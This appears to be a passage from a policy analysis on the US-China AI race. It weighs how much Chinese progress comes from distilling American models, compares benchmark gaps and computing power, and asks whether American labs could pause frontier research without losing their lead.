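The model's last assumption is doubtful, however, because Chinese developers can keep distilling the best existing American model until they catch up with it, even if no better one appears. As a rough test, consider the period between late April and the end of August 2026. The public American frontier rose by only 0.8 points on Epoch's scores, while the Chinese frontier rose by 6.3 points, from Kimi K2.6 to Kimi K3. The gap fell from 10.7 points to 5.2. If Chinese progress had depended mainly on the speed of new American releases, it should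 have slowed, unless the effect takes longer than four months to appear.

The share of Chinese progress that comes from American models may affect whether China could move ahead more than how quickly it would catch up, because a country that relied entirely on distillation would stall near the American level.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States could accept losing some of its lead because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. If research speed translated directly into points, an American laboratory that had lost its whole lead could gain 26.6 points a year against China's 14, and would regain a seven-point lead in about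 seven months.

That advantage isn't visible in recent scores. The American frontier rose about 11 points in the nine months from December 2025, or roughly 15 a year, slightly less than the Chinese pace. Parrack's ratio could still be correct, since following is easier than leading, but it would only be visible once the two countries were level. Parrack also calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can distil American models or steal their weights. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean limiting research while continuing to deploy AI, which would leave distillation possible.

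mtslive suggests that American laboratories could preserve their lead by slowing public releases while continuing research internally, since Chinese developers would have less to copy. The lag between publicly released models would still shrink.

The share hardly matters for short pauses. If American progress stopped for a month and Chinese progress did not slow at all, a six-month lead would shrink to five months. Abu Baker concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could begin a slowdown without an international agreement. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) also gives an optimistic assessment of the lead but calls for reciprocal restraint from China.

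For longer slowdowns, tilmanr and Schaeffer would look at distillation first, because its influence is plausibly large and American companies can act against it. Blocking it would also provide some of the missing evidence. If Chinese progress then slowed markedly while access to chips stayed the same, distillation had probably contributed a lot.
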